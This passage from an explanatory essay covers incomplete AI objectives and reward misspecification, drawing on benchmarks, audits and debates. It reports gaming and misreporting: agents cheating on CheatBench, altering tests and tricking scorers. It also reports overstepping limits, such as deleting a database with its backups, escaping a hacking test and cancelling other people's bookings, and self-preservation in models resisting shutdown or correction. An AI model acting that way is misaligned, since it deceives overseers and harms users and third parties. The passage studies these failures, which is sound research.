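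The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt uses the same trick, the method has no better attempt to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models were competent enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, so they hardly tried anything else. They tested several remedies, including credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, a longer record of its past moves and a bonus for less predictable output. None of these changed the outcome, though a large bonus made the output incoherent.

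Too little exploration can't be the whole explanation. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of 24 by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. If their episodes were equally long, a model that discovered laps would have gained very little by switching. In Absent Supervisor, taking the short cut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is away. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. It could hardly have earned that much visible reward if it had often taken the short cut under supervision, so it had probably learned to take it mainly when the supervisor was away.

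### Cheating when honest work keeps failing

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on assignments where the context makes clear that the user expects independent work. Each agentic assignment offers an opportunity to cheat, usually through a clue to an existing answer. In one, a manager wants to assess the agent's ability to design proteins, and an old log file gives the location of a colleague's accepted designs. The agent is counted as cheating if it opens the colleague's file, but not if it only notices the log. The table gives the percentage of attempts that involved cheating in three of the ten categories. For software, it gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent cheated at least once.

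| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 45 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 94 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
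| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

The average also includes sycophancy, scored by how far an agent shifts a probability estimate towards the user's opinion. The sycophancy score ranged from 9 to 35.

These figures show what agents do when honest effort keeps failing and a dishonest answer is within reach, not how often they cheat in everyday use. Honest work could not pass several of the checks. The writing checker passed only text that closely matched another candidate's submission. The checker for a puzzle about counting jigsaw pieces rejected the correct count and accepted a planted number. In the protein task, only planted sequences passed. After seven rejected designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next command. A low score doesn't guarantee that an agent is honest either, because it may cheat in ways that the benchmark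 does not cover.

By the test used for the boat, these are mostly flawed measures, because the users want to learn what the agent can do and a copied answer misleads them. But the prompts usually don't say that copying is banned, so one can also see honesty as an omitted value. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and it rose to 79.6% when the added sentence instead told the model to solve the problem itself and submit its own work.

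*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' most common reason, they found, was to learn how a test's scorer worked in order to trick it.

### What social media feeds leave out

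In the recommendation model described earlier, an optimiser drove diversity and well-being to zero. Real feeds have milder effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. The algorithm favoured tweets it predicted users would engage with, for example by replying or retweeting. For each of 806 American users, Milli and colleagues collected the ten tweets at the top of the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated their own set of tweets in random order. The table gives the effect of the ranking in standard deviations of the ratings.

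| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweet expresses | +0.47 |
| Hostility that the tweet expresses towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed very slightly more overall than the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. The ranking also made them feel worse about people on the other political side, an effect its objective did not include.

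Milli and colleagues tried something close to the test for sorting faults. They re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user had said they wanted to see, a better measure of their wishes than engagement. The new feed contained less anger than the engagement-ranked feed but about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents, and readers' feelings about those opponents were not significantly different. The unpopular political tweets therefore came from a flawed measure. Goodwill between opponents looks like an omitted value, because measuring each user's wishes more accurately would not protect it.

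The evidence for that last point is limited. Milli and colleagues could re-rank only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. They also measured feelings immediately after each tweet. They note that a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests one way the flawed measure works. The researchers studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They then compared users' ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders)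 to 1 (identical orders). Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted scored −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a slight match instead.

Replies may explain some of this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to content that did not. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to argue, the algorithm may count the reply as interest and show them more of the same. This remains a hypothesis, since Epstein and colleagues did not test the cause directly and had usable records of only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people.

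### Why trained systems are not exact maximisers

Most of this evidence, especially from tests of language models, concerns flawed measures, partly because they are easier to study than omissions. A researcher can plant a bad checker and count how often a model exploits it. To detect an omission, someone has to think of the missing value and measure it separately, as Milli and colleagues did. Training for reasoning models also relies heavily on mathematics and code, where automatic checks supply the reward and a faulty check is an obvious weakness. The studies therefore do not show that omissions are rarer in practice or less harmful.

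The studies also show that trained systems behave differently from the maximisers in the theorems. GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating when told "Don't cheat!", whereas a system that maximised only a checker's verdict would ignore those words, because they do not change the checker. Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. They replaced the original prompt, which asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms and so was impossible to satisfy by honest play, with a request to show chess ability against other players. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. Cheating also varied with the software used to run the agent. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with one set of tools and 97% with another. These models' behaviour depends on habits from training and on the situation they seem to be in, as well as on the score.

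Training can also stop well short of the best score even when the reward has no fault. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without walking into the water, and the visible and hidden scores are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. The agent loses a point with every step and drowning ends the episode, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. Reaching the goal would have scored far more, but they rarely reached it. This fits the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which training has almost no effect on behaviour that the system almost never produces.

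A system may also lack the means to push an omitted value to its limit. Twitter's algorithm could choose only among tweets that people had written. It made readers feel worse about their opponents by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Theorem 1 predicts a much larger drop, to the lowest possible value, for an optimiser with full control.

Greater ability removes some of these limits. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and were less likely to use the ones they found. But other factors also matter, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than any other agent in the main comparison. Its low rate may reflect training against such behaviour or a failure to find the clues, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

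## Whether a system that understands the intention avoids the problem

A common objection to the stories about wishes is that the genie understands too little for something so powerful. A machine able to rearrange the world would surely understand that people who want their mother out of a burning building want her alive. Language models have made this objection more persuasive, because people give them short, loosely worded requests every day and usually get roughly what they meant. If more capable systems keep filling in what people leave out, an incomplete objective need not do much harm.

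### The dumb superintelligence

In 2019 Russell asked his readers to imagine a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objected that such a machine would be far smarter than any person yet lack common sense. She argued that people's emotions, desires and sense of self are hard to separate from their intelligence, and she expected the same of any machine with general intelligence. Its objectives would develop with its other abilities, through its place in human society, and common sense and values would temper its pursuit of them. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove this.

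She later called such examples "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence" in a public debate, as *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* reports. The term seems to come from Richard Loosemore, a critic of the standard arguments about AI risk. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* dismissed a class of doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent, including one in which a machine sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He reasoned that a machine so confused about pleasure would be just as confused about much else, and would never have become powerful.

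Any system that could outmanoeuvre governments would have to predict what people want and how they will react, so it probably wouldn't be dangerous because it misunderstood them. But a system can predict people accurately and still harm them. A swindler who sells worthless shares to pensioners knows that they want a safe income, and could not deceive them otherwise.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligent". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an account of a podcast debate between the two, suggests that Russell meant able to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to helpful. In Mitchell's sense, a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would not be intelligent. Both uses are reasonable, but a machine that is intelligent only in Russell's sense would be no harder to build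 if we called it something else.

### Knowledge, instructions and rewards

A machine can know an intention simply in the sense that it can predict what people would approve of. The intention might also be expressed in the instruction the system receives, or in the reward that shaped its behaviour during training. Suppose a company wants a coding agent to repair faulty software, and the agent can either fix the fault or alter the tests so that they pass.

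| Where the intention is | In this example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's knowledge | It predicts that the company would object to altered tests | It alters them regardless |
| The instruction | The prompt tells it to fix the fault and leave the tests alone | Training gave passing the tests more weight than obeying the prompt |
| The reward | Altered tests score badly, even if nobody in the company would have noticed | The score is wrong in cases that nobody checked |

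Suppose an agent earns 1 point if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An honest repair makes them pass 60% of the time, and altering the tests always does. An agent that maximises expected reward will alter the tests, because its expected reward is 1 point for doing so and 0.6 for the honest repair. Its prediction that the company would object doesn't change these values, and neither does the prompt, unless disobeying it affects the score.

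Now suppose a checker catches altered tests 10% of the time, and the agent then loses a point. Altering the tests is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, still more than the 0.6 for an honest repair. An honest repair is better only if the checker catches more than 20% of alterations. The agent's knowledge of what the company wants now affects its behaviour, but the agent may be using that knowledge to guess what the checker will look for.

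### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the objection in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers write the objective while the system is still simple and their own understanding of human values is imperfect. The system may later understand those values completely, but it will use that understanding to pursue the objective it already has. Parts of his argument appear in Matthew Barnett's 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

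Programmers could try telling the early system to adopt better values once it can understand them. But they would have to turn "better values" into criteria that the early system could apply, and any mistake in the criteria would persist. As Barnett points out, the genie in this argument follows its objective exactly and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant by it.

A research agenda from MIRI gives the example of people and natural selection, which "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this do not adopt that aim or decide that contraception is abhorrent.

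The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell made a similar reply to him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He accepted that the machine might be well aware of the problems. But if the best plan for its goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value, so the machine does not count those problems against the plan. Greater skill does not change this, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

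Russell's reply holds by definition for a machine that optimises a fixed objective, which he called the standard model of AI. It is much less decisive for a system such as a language model, whose behaviour comes partly from imitating people and partly from rewards. The dispute therefore depends on how closely trained systems resemble the standard model.

Many readers took Yudkowsky's essay on the Outcome Pump as a prediction that AI would lack common sense, which put it at the centre of the argument. In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky explained that the essay is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its beliefs. He put the amount between a hundred bits and a billion, and used 13,333 bits as an illustration. He wrote that he had not claimed in the essay that getting them in would be hard, and that it might be as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no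 answers. He added that even in 2007 he would have expected a superintelligence to predict people's answers about the burning building at least as well as language models now do.

With this clarification, the evidence from language models doesn't refute the essay, but the essay also proves less. If the information might be easy to supply, the parable gives no reason to think that building a safe system is difficult. Showing that it is difficult requires a separate argument that designers don't know how to make a system care about the information once they have it.

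### Barnett's challenge

Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected advanced AI to understand human values. His post was about another problem they had described as hard, specifying a function that scores outcomes as people would. A system that understands people does not necessarily provide such a function, because it might lie or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether an outcome was good or bad, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models to serve as an adequate "human value function" that designers could put into a machine.

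Barnett cited Soares's talk about the enchanted broom as evidence that MIRI had thought this part hard. Soares had called the flood a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and his first explanation was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quoted Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

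The post started a long dispute about who had predicted what, but its more lasting point is that designers can now turn a system's knowledge of an intention into a score and use it to train or check other systems. If a model can recognise that breaking the vase, the socket or the wall would be bad, designers don't need to list each one separately.

Barnett suggested that connecting such a function to a general-purpose maximiser could hypothetically produce a benevolent AI. This is doubtful because Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation against a learned judge can make the results worse. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement. Human-level judgement may be enough for a system that consults it as people do, but not for one that searches billions of options for the judge's mistakes.

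Barnett also observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended as well as understanding it, a claim that does not depend on a maximiser. A year later, he wrote that many people thinking about AI safety around 2015 had pictured a system that would rigidly pursue its assigned goal to a logical extreme, whereas language models usually carried out instructions as the user meant them. This is evidence about behaviour, so the reply that the genie knows but doesn't care is not enough to dismiss it. It leaves open whether the behaviour would persist under much stronger optimisation.

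### Understanding that comes early

Bensinger assumed that designers must fix a system's objective before it understands much. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* attributes this assumption to the expectation that an AI might improve too suddenly for developers to use its understanding safely. Neural networks have instead improved fairly predictably during training. Developers can therefore pause it after a model has learned concepts such as human flourishing but before it becomes dangerous, and direct the model's motivation towards those concepts.

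Training on human ratings already works partly in this way. A limited number of ratings can shape a model's behaviour across a wide range of requests because the model has already learned the relevant concepts from text, and the ratings only have to indicate which ones to act on.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this early grasp of ideas such as honesty makes those ideas more likely to shape a system's motives. It also points out that the comparison with contraception is imperfect, because natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, whereas developers can train a model that already has the concept they want it to follow.

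Understanding people's intentions makes a system more likely to act on them, but does not guarantee that it will. Training rewards behaviour, and a system that acts on those intentions only while somebody is checking can behave identically during training to one that always does. One reader made this point in reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that models now understand human values before they are capable enough to be lethal, so training can aim at that understanding, but that either deception or real concern could produce the rewarded behaviour. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* also concedes that its proposals would provide only a loose initial match with human values, which might not last as the system went on learning.

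### Misunderstanding on purpose

People often understand a request perfectly and still do something else that fits its wording. *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024) gives the example of a parent who tells a child it is time to put the tablet down. The child puts it on a table and keeps watching videos. A tenant whose landlord asks for "some weeding" might pull out three weeds and stop.

The paper is a commentary on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which argues that proxy failure is an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. According to the commentary, that framework assumes that someone has a goal that is hard to convey and substitutes a simpler one. The parent had no difficulty conveying the goal. The child knew what the parent wanted, and needed that knowledge to find a reading that avoided it.

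*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* reports a survey of 260 parents about 425 children, which found that exploiting loopholes was common and took varied forms. It proposes that people do this when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. Other experiments, reported in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), found that both adults and children expect milder consequences for using a loophole than for refusing openly, which suggests why loopholes are attractive.

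An optimiser need not want to watch videos, as the child does, or fear punishment. The human cases therefore show that understanding an intention does not ensure compliance, but they are weak evidence of how often a machine that understands would not comply. According to the commentary, designers may miss the danger because they automatically infer the goal behind a reward function, as they would with any remark by another person. They may not realise that the function, which is all that most machines optimise, differs from what they wanted.

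Adding exceptions to a request gives a determined child more loopholes, so a parent may do better to say, "You know what I mean," which appeals to an understanding they already share. This appeal has no effect on a machine that only optimises its reward function, but it might work on a language model, because training has made the model's behaviour depend on the meaning of its instructions.

### What recent models do

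*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether language models can misunderstand people on purpose. Each model had its own goal and received an ambiguous instruction from a user whose wishes conflicted with that goal. Some scenarios relied on what a word usually implies, as "some" implies "not all", and others on sentences with more than one possible structure or on differences in power between the parties. Proprietary models and the stronger open-source ones could identify the ambiguity and exploit it for their own goal. The models that exploited it reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict.

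In these scenarios, better understanding made the loophole easier to use. But Choi and colleagues supplied the conflicting goal themselves, so the experiment shows an ability to exploit loopholes but doesn't establish a tendency to look for them without encouragement from the prompt. Training with a faulty reward could introduce such a goal without anyone intending it.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe three from 2026. An agent on a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. An OpenAI model escaped a hacking test and broke into another company's systems. A third agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that AI has not yet learned to grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible.

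The incidents do not show that a system avoids the problem if it understands the intention. The gym agent presumably inferred a good deal of context, including which class its user meant and how the booking system worked. It may have failed to realise that the user would object to taking another person's place, or it may have predicted the objection and carried on. The outcome would be the same either way, but the remedies would differ. In the hacking case, the agents usually aimed to trick the scorer, which suggests that the reward was more to blame than any confusion about the request.

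CheatBench provides evidence for both sides. Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's file just after writing that it should not, so understanding the intention did not make it comply. But GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating when told not to, so stating the intention in the instruction greatly changes some models' behaviour.

Training on rewards can weaken that influence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning made models exploit flawed tests more often, though nothing suggests that it made them worse at understanding their users. A better explanation is that the training taught them habits that sometimes override what users want.

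None of this evidence measures how often models follow the intention behind ordinary requests. Tests like CheatBench are designed to find failures, and the incidents became known because something went wrong. Most ordinary requests are for an email, a summary or a small program, where a perverse reading would gain little. Models' success with them is good evidence for Barnett's description of everyday use. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient", a measure of how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. Measuring it on a representative sample of requests could help to settle how common the problem is.

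### What the objection defeats

The objection refutes the idea that a powerful machine would cause a disaster by taking a sentence too literally. It also removes one reason for pessimism, that designers would have to write out human values by hand. Models can learn a great deal about those values from text, and developers can use what the models learn. Barnett's prediction that near-future systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron looks sound for that and similar requests.

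The theorems about incomplete objectives still apply to an optimiser that understands what people value, because they never assumed that it was ignorant. In Theorem 1, only the proxy determines the robot's choices, so every step of the proof would hold even if the robot had perfect knowledge of people's values. That knowledge can protect people only if the robot's choices depend on it, as they did in the simulation by Shah and colleagues. Training determines how far a system's choices depend on what it knows about people, and good answers to questions about human values do not show how far they do.

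## Ways to limit the damage

Researchers have proposed four main ways to limit the harm from an incomplete objective without first writing down everything people value. The system can avoid changing things its objective omits, people can revise the objective while the system runs, the system can treat the objective as evidence of what its designers wanted, or it can optimise less. Each approach has been proved to work under certain conditions, but each proof assumes that designers already have some other information.

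### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a rule to their model requiring the robot to keep every attribute the proxy doesn't mention at its starting value. The designers also write the proxy so that it scores the mentioned attributes exactly as true utility would with the others held fixed. Proposition 2 follows because, as long as the robot obeys the rule, the proxy score equals true utility, and raising one therefore raises the other.

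The recommender that started at (3, 3, 6, 6) had a true utility of 18. A rule that it must keep diversity and well-being at 6 leaves 28 units of budget for revenue and engagement quality. It can raise each of these to about 3.74, which brings true utility to 19.5, compared with 14.1 without the rule. The rule puts the best state, worth 20, out of reach, but the loss here is small. The loss is larger when the starting point is poor. A site that began with 2 of everything could reach only 17.6. The rule also doesn't correct mistakes about the attributes that the objective does mention. If the designers gave revenue ten times the weight of engagement quality, the first site would finish at 17.8, slightly worse than it started.

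The larger difficulty is that designers would need a list of everything to keep unchanged, and the objective was incomplete because they had no such list. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to discourage change in general.

One way to limit the damage is to reward the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this stops working once the task requires an irreversible step. A robot that has broken an egg for an omelette has already lost the reward, so that reward no longer discourages it from setting the kitchen on fire.

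*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna's team proposed in 2018, accounts for the size of a change by comparing the agent's options with those it would have had by following some default, such as doing nothing. Suppose a state is *n* steps from where the agent is now and *m* steps from where the default would have left it. The penalty for that state is γᵐ − γⁿ, or zero if that is negative, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, moving a state from five steps away to seven adds a penalty of 0.11. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase permanently out of reach, so the penalty for a state that was five steps away is 0.59. A fire gets a larger penalty than a broken egg because it rules out more states.

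*Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing how well it could do on a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the formula. For each function, the agent estimates how well it could do after the action it is considering and how well it could do after a step of doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, multiplied by a constant λ. If an action lowers one achievable score from 10 to 6 and raises another from 5 to 9, the penalty is 4λ, because gains count as well as losses. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from gaining control over its surroundings as well as from closing off options.

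The 2020 method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a possible next task, averaged over every state that such a task might require. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses some of this reward.

### The agent that saves the sushi

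An agent that wants to preserve future options may also stop people from using them up. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. No future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt. This incentive can be very strong. Suppose a world will permanently change from an old state to a new one unless the agent intervenes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prefers to block the change unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to require the new state as the old one.

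Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by adding an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too. The diner eats the sushi by default, so the agent gets no credit for saving it. They prove that, in worlds where nothing happens by chance, no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than the default does. The agent then has no reason to depart from the default except to do its task.

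The table shows how often trained agents caused trouble per episode. In the third column, a box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it aside or into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The last two worlds have several such boxes and some coins to collect.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes (of two) | Traps boxes (of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
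| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with a default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the method with a default avoided both problems, but the exact calculation was already too large to run on a grid with three boxes. The neural network made the calculation feasible and still prevented about two thirds of the side effects on that grid.

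The method depends on a sensible default, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of one to future work. "Doing nothing" is clear for a robot standing in a room but not for a car at motorway speed. Designers also have to decide when the comparison starts. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the robot compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on, the broken vase becomes part of the default once the door is open, so the robot has no reason to close the door. If it compares everything with never having left the house, it closes the door.

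That second comparison can make a robot undo its own work. Suppose its task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot collects its reward, then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is intact, rather than for removing it. Designers would then have to say which effects belong to the task, though that is easier than listing every effect that doesn't.

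Chance causes another problem. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, the robot should not restrain the visitor on those visits or break the vase itself on the others. To tell the cases apart, it would need to know what this particular visitor would have done. Replaying the visit in a simulator can show this, but it is unclear how a robot in a real house could find out.

### Waiting for a better objective

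Turner and colleagues give another reason for keeping options open. Their agent starts with a range of possible objectives and learns which is right at some unknown later time. They compare it to an Uber driver who has no customer yet and waits somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

They prove that the agent's expected result is the sum of two parts, the average reward it collects before the correction and its ability, when the correction comes, to pursue whichever objective turns out to be true. If the chance of a correction is the same at every step, *p*, the agent should act as if each state were worth

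(1 − *p*) × average immediate reward + *p* × average score achievable from there once the truth is known

and discount the future more heavily, since a correction may come first. Suppose the agent averages 1 point a step with the vase broken and 0.5 with it intact, and could later achieve 8 points with it broken and 10 with it intact. If it will stay in whichever state it chooses until the correction, it should spare the vase only if *p* is above 20%. An agent that expects no correction simply maximises the average of the objectives it started with.

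Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation against this standard in two small worlds, one with a box that the agent could trap and one with a person it could bump into. They revealed the true objective halfway through. Across 1,000 random objectives, the cautious agent using this method beat an ordinary one 78% of the time in the box world but only 49% in the person world. When the true objective penalised the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points more than the ordinary one in the box world and 495 more in the person world. When the true objective rewarded the side effect, it scored only 2 and 20 points less, because it could still cause the side effect after the objective was revealed.

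Random objectives are a poor substitute for human ones, and Turner and colleagues accept that designers may find the range of possible objectives as hard to specify as the objective itself. They also warn that an agent may keep its own options open in ways that are bad for people. It might stop people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or travel too far away for anyone to reach it.

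### Revising the objective as the system runs

The recommender's proxy was a good guide until the site reached (5, 5, 5, 5), so the designers could have replaced it at that point. In an extension of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people inspect the state at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy.

Inspection alone does not guarantee any gain, because the robot might destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a little revenue and do more harm than good before anyone could react. If the robot is the worst that the model allows, the best strategy is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one, and wastes none of those resources.

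By Theorem 3, designers should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility that an attribute adds per unit of budget. The proxy should score these attributes as true utility would with all the others held at their present values. Any efficient improvement in this proxy then raises true utility, provided that the robot stays close enough to the present state, because budget moves from attributes where it adds less to attributes where it adds more. Farther away, the order of the sensitivities may change, and the guarantee no longer holds.

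By this test, the designers' original proxy was right at the recommender's starting point and stays right until all four sensitivities are equal, at (5, 5, 5, 5).

The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by 0.1 a day, and both stood at 4.9 at the last review. A week later both have reached 5.6, and true utility has slipped from 20 to 19.8. The designers can recover the loss by switching the proxy to diversity and well-being, to which true utility is now more sensitive. If they wait a month, the site will already have reached its final state, with a true utility of 14.1. A faster optimiser needs more frequent reviews, and reviews cannot help if the system finishes before the first one, as Wiener feared in 1960.

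Revision can also stall before reaching the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), true utility is 19.2, and three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy can mention only two attributes, no choice is safe under Theorem 3, because the robot might reduce the third. The method in Proposition 5 avoids this by combining revision with the rule that the robot must hold unmentioned attributes constant. At each review, the designers mention only the most and the least sensitive attributes. Under the model's assumptions, this process converges to the best state.

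Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. The proxy may need to include any attribute at some stage, so designers have to be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities. People use proxies because they can't do these things, so anyone who met the conditions would hardly need a proxy. The robot would also have to keep constant attributes that may be impossible to measure. The result also relies on the same compactness condition as Theorem 2.

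Neth thinks a weaker version, which he calls "chill optimization", is more plausible. People choose the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop the system when true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat the process. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but the method doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true utility may fall from the start.

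It may be hard to tell even whether the system is making things better or worse. If well-being takes a month to respond to a change in the feed, weekly reviews will miss the turning point. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the system is helping. Using several proxies at once is another option, but they may all leave out the same thing.

Revising the proxy in any way also requires the system to accept the change. A system that maximises its present proxy has a reason to prevent changes that would lower its score on it. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is arguably easier to make systems accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state.

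### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. People interpret speech in the same way. When they hear "some of the apples are red", they usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

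In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which none of her maps contained. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it produces good behaviour in the test environment:

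probability of the stated reward ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what the designer wants from the reward she wrote. Alice's maps had no lava, so her reward would have produced the same behaviour there whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about her view of lava as it was before. It does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written a different reward.

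Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three possible rewards for each square of lava. It loses 0.1 points with each step. The direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, while the route around the lava takes ten steps.

| Reward per square of lava | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +19.4 | −1.0 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| −10 | −20.6 | −1.0 |
| Average of the three | −0.6 | −1.0 |
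| Worst of the three | −20.6 | −1.0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which takes it around the lava. Uncertainty alone would not keep it out, because the direct route still has the higher average reward.

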